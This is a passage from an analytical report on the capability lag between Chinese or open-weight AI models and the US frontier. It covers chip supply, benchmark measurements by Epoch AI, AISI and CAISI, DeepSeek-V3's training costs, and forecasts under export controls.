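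Larger companies have the same problem. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. A developer that turns users away also loses revenue it could spend on chips. China's six leading AI companies already earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

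### Cheap power, subsidies and pooling

China has some advantages that partly offset its chip shortage. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Plentiful power makes it practical to run inefficient chips. At Horinger's rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 1.8 gigawatts, slightly less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

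Cheap power does little to reduce the cost penalty because electricity is a small part of the total cost. It helps more where developers have chips but cannot get enough power for them, which is the opposite of China's problem.

State support can lower what a developer pays. The Chinese government has promoted the building of computing centres through its East Data, West Computing programme. According to Hanso (2025), the programme aimed to raise national capacity to 300 × 10^18 operations per second at 32-bit precision in 2025. While the supply of chips is fixed, a subsidy for buying them mostly raises their price. Funding for chip factories can increase supply later, if manufacturers can also get the equipment.

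Pooling can make better use of chips that China already has. In December 2025 China activated a network that connects computing centres in 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that the network is 98 percent as efficient as a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the claim needs independent confirmation before anyone applies it to frontier training. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 1,243 miles of fibre, which is too slow for the constant exchanges between chips that work on the same layer of a model. A developer could still use distant sites to run separate experiments, serve users or generate attempts in reinforcement learning, and keep its best cluster free for training.

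## The predicted lag against the observed one

Scharre expected hardware-restricted developers to run two to three years behind the frontier. At his growth rates, the lag formula gives about 15 months for a developer with a sixteenth of its rival's compute. On most tests since 2023, the best Chinese or open-weight models have matched American models released three to ten months earlier.

### How Epoch AI counts the months

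The longest record of the lag comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In data up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four months to 14, peaking in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

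Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In October 2025 it put the average lag of open models at three months, or about 7 points. In its May 2026 update, which covers January through May, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points.

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so one would expect the two comparisons to agree more closely than three months and seven months. Part of the difference comes from the rule for when one model has caught up with another. For open models, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model had to score higher outright, the four months would become six. American companies also released strong open models in the early years. Meta's Llama 2, from July 2023, outscored the first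 Qwen models, which Alibaba released that September.

A gap measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops when the follower releases a better model. In mid-April 2026 the leading Chinese model was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, with 149.9 points. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, so a strict comparison put China more than eight months behind. Treating those two scores as equal would have given a lag of five months, because the next American model to pull clearly ahead was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Moonshot then released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with 151.6 points, and the strict figure fell to five months.

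### One model, several lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several evaluators tested it within weeks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. It also reports results on simulated company networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

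The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested AI systems on software engineering, science, mathematics and cyber skills. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical model to combine the results and estimate each system's odds of solving a task. In a third comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

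| Test | Closed model at GLM-5.2's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The same model's lag is therefore twice as long on one test as on another. The lag is longest on the networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long sequence of steps. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

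The lag on cyber skills had shortened. AISI had measured it at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months in July 2026. But it warned that open models might not soon repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The next estimate of the lag was longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on a separate cyber version of the index on 16 October 2026, and it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this alone doesn't prove that the lag grew. The same page gives a lag of about seven months for a very different skill, reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

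### What distorts the figures

Open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers train more for the public ones. Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by more on a private coding benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 solved 75 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Some of the wider gap may reflect a harder test, which separates models more clearly. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker on PortBench than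 the older Opus 4.6.

All five models in CAISI's main comparison scored 95 percent or more on its three mathematics tests, so those tests are almost no help in judging who is ahead. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Such gaps are a limited measure of lag, because the same lag in months produces a smaller difference in points as scores approach a test's maximum. Qian observes that people keep describing China as catching up although evaluations have consistently shown its models behind.

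Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counts 19 on which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. K3 ranked third, behind those two models, on the Artificial Analysis index, which Moonshot does not control.

In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the independent Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After the November rule on rented computing, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In between, Artificial Analysis had revised its method, adding tests on which Chinese models did worse, and American companies had released stronger models. These four scores alone don't show how much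 each change contributed to the wider gap.

Unreleased models affect the figures too, because an index can only include models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk estimates that this hides about two months of the American lead, which would make the lead nine months instead of seven. Chinese companies sometimes hold models back as well. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk.

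Outside evaluators can make an open model look worse than it is if they run it badly. To rule this out, CAISI, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

Together, the known distortions probably make the measured lag too short. Six or seven months is a better estimate for mid-2026 than three or four, and nine would not be surprising.

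### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 at a reported cost of about $6 million, has cast more doubt on projections like Scharre's than any other model. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, according to Josephson. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100.

The figures for V3 are consistent with one another. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the chip-hours gives 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, about a third of an H800's peak on 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 2,000 chips would have finished in 58 days. The reported cost is a little over $2 per chip-hour, so it amounts to rent on the chips for that one run.

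The cost of V3's final training run excludes DeepSeek's spending on experiments, failed runs, data, salaries and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. It is also much less than the price of the cluster. If the final run took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, all of that compute would have cost around $60 million, but DeepSeek's actual share may have been quite different.

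V3 is not a counterexample to Scharre's projection that matching the frontier in 2024 on chips that had stopped improving in 2020 would cost about $1 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which are about three times as fast as the A100 of 2020, and V3 did not match the frontier of its day. OpenAI had already released its reasoning model o1, and five weeks after V3 it released the smaller o3-mini, which scored 141.6 on the ECI against V3's 133.1.

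V3 is a much better match for the other half of the projection, the falling cost of a fixed capability. Scharre's printed figure for a GPT-4-level model in 2024 was $7 million, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported for a somewhat better model. (On chips frozen in 2020, the corrected figure is $13 million.)

The compute also roughly matches the prediction. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 6.4 times as much as V3. At Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to reproduce GPT-4 should have fallen 5.8-fold in the 21 months between the two releases. V3 needed slightly less compute than that implies and scored seven points higher than GPT-4, so methods must have improved faster than Scharre assumed.

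It is hard to say how much faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, with training compute that Epoch AI puts at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 passed that score six months later with an eighth of the compute, a rate that would amount to a 60-fold fall over a year. But Epoch AI labels the estimate for Sonnet speculative, and DeepSeek may have been more efficient than Anthropic all along. V3 is good evidence that catching up had come to require little compute, but it doesn't test how much compute is needed to keep pace.

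### Measured compute in the lag formula

Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates for several models. GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is the most suitable of these for the American side. The estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative. The last column shows how long before each Chinese model's release the American frontier had passed that model's score.

| Chinese model | Release | GPT-5's compute relative to it | Predicted lag, Scharre's rates | Predicted lag, tenfold progress a year | Observed lag |
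|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 16 times | 15 months | 9–10 months | 7–8 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 11 times | 13 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 4.4 times | 8 months | 5 months | 5 months |

The predicted lags are in the right order, longer for developers that had less compute. At Scharre's rates, they are one and a half to more than two times as long as the observed lags. With tenfold progress, which is Ho's best guess, they come within about two months of the observed lags.

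These results depend on choosing GPT-5 to represent the frontier. Using Grok 4 instead would give DeepSeek-V3.2 a ratio of 119 and a predicted lag of 26 months, but Grok 4 is a poor measure of the compute needed to reach the frontier, since GPT-5 scored higher with far less.

The ratio of 16 for DeepSeek-V3.2 happens to match the Institute for Progress's estimate, which was for total compute. The institute estimates a lead of about 13 months without distillation, which falls between the two predictions in the table. Distillation halves that lead, bringing it close to the observed lag.

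The basic model also predicts that, at Scharre's rates, a developer whose compute stops growing should advance at a little under half the frontier's speed. DeepSeek offers a rough test, because R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 that December took nearly the same training compute. In Epoch AI's scores, with data to December 2025, DeepSeek gained 5.3 points between those models, from 139.3 to 144.6. Over almost the same period, OpenAI gained 11 points, from 141.0 with o3-mini to 152.0 with GPT-5.2. The ratio of the two gains is very close to the prediction, but each score is uncertain by a few points, so the agreement may be partly luck.

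### Why the observed lag is shorter

Scharre's predicted lag of two to three years assumes a higher cost penalty than developers have actually paid. On the reading given earlier, the lag is the time algorithms need to make up for worse chips. With a tenfold penalty, that takes more than two years. But the mix of rented, smuggled and Chinese chips available in 2026 implies an average penalty of only 2.0 to 2.5 times, which algorithms make up for in 8 to 11 months at the rate of progress he uses. Leaks in the controls therefore explain most of the gap between the predicted lag and the observed one.

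The lag formula is based on the compute developers actually used, so porous controls cannot explain why it gives 15 months, but faster algorithmic progress could. For a 16-fold ratio to produce a seven-month lag, the compute needed for a given capability would have to fall about 35-fold a year, which is within the range of published estimates but well above Ho's best guess. A four-month lag would require a fall of more than 1,000-fold a year, so if that were the true lag, something other than general progress in methods would have to be helping the followers.

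Distillation is the obvious candidate to explain the difference between the predicted and observed lags. The fourfold saving estimated earlier would leave a lag of about 8 months at Scharre's rates, or 5 months with tenfold progress, though combining the saving with the faster rate probably counts part of it twice.

A lag averaged over 2025 includes an episode that helped followers a great deal and may not recur. R1 followed o1 within months, even though Epoch AI puts its training compute at about a tenth of o1's, based on a very uncertain estimate for o1. Reasoning improved efficiency much more than most innovations do, and everyone was trying to work out how to do it at the same time.

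Measurement error could also account for several months of the difference between the predicted and observed lags. If the American lead is two months longer once unreleased models are counted, a measured lag of seven months is really nine, and tenfold progress explains it without a contribution from distillation. Scharre's slower rate of progress, combined with distillation, explains a lag of eight months equally well. The evidence so far is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

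The short lag has become harder to explain because the formula assumes that frontier training compute keeps growing, and no publicly known run exceeded Grok 4's between July 2025 and July 2026. If frontier runs had stopped growing, a 16-fold ratio would mean a lag of more than 14 months even with tenfold algorithmic progress a year, because the old frontier models would have used as much compute as the new ones. If the growth instead went into reinforcement learning and experiments, which estimates of training compute capture poorly, the ratios in the table may also be wrong, and nobody outside the companies can check in which direction.

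### What laboratory leaders expect

In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) contrasted Chinese executives' sober view of the race with the image of a country catching up quickly. Tang Jie of Z.ai was more pessimistic than most. Epoch AI quoted him in April as saying that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening".

By June Tang sounded different. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", the Hindustan Times reports. Early 2027 was at least seven months away, so Musk's forecast implied a lag at least as long as the recent average.

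Tang's two remarks are compatible if he thought the gap was widening at the start of the year but believed Z.ai could reverse this. He also had reasons to sound confident by the summer. According to CAISI, Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, its market value had since risen about tenfold to $65 billion, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai.

Public statements have been gloomier since the November rule, and the heads of Tencent and Alibaba have both warned of a shortage of computing power. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Until the next model appears, each month of delay adds a month to the measured lag.

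### Forecasts after the November rule

In September, Mozilla estimated that open models were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware compares that estimate with a possible nine-month lag if defences against distillation hold. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 as a gap in intelligence, although that figure covered only cyber skills.

The lag formula suggests that the new rule alone would not widen the lag to nine months. Rented computing made up nearly a quarter of China's supply. If Chinese developers lost all of it, the compute ratio would grow by a third and the lag by about a month and a half at Scharre's rates, or a month with tenfold progress. To widen the lag from six months to nine, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. Start-ups that rented most of their training compute could fall that far behind, and so could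 a company that can no longer distil. For China's large technology companies, which have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, nine months seems too pessimistic unless distillation mattered more to them than they admit.

If the lag widens, the change will also take time to appear. Even if Chinese developers had released nothing after the rule took effect on 19 November, a six-month lag could not have grown to nine months before mid-February 2027.

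Forecasts for the following years differ mainly on Chinese chip production. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly, but was much less certain about later years. The AI Futures Project expected the gap to stay about the same size. It assumed that controls would tighten and make computing more expensive for Chinese companies, which in 2025 were already spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies.

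The Hindustan Times expects the next year to be particularly painful for China, but doubts that the restrictions will work forever. It cites a UBS estimate that domestic manufacturers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. A rising share doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese developers have more chips, since it would also rise if imports stopped and domestic production stayed flat. The lag depends on how much total compute China's leading developers have relative to their American rivals.
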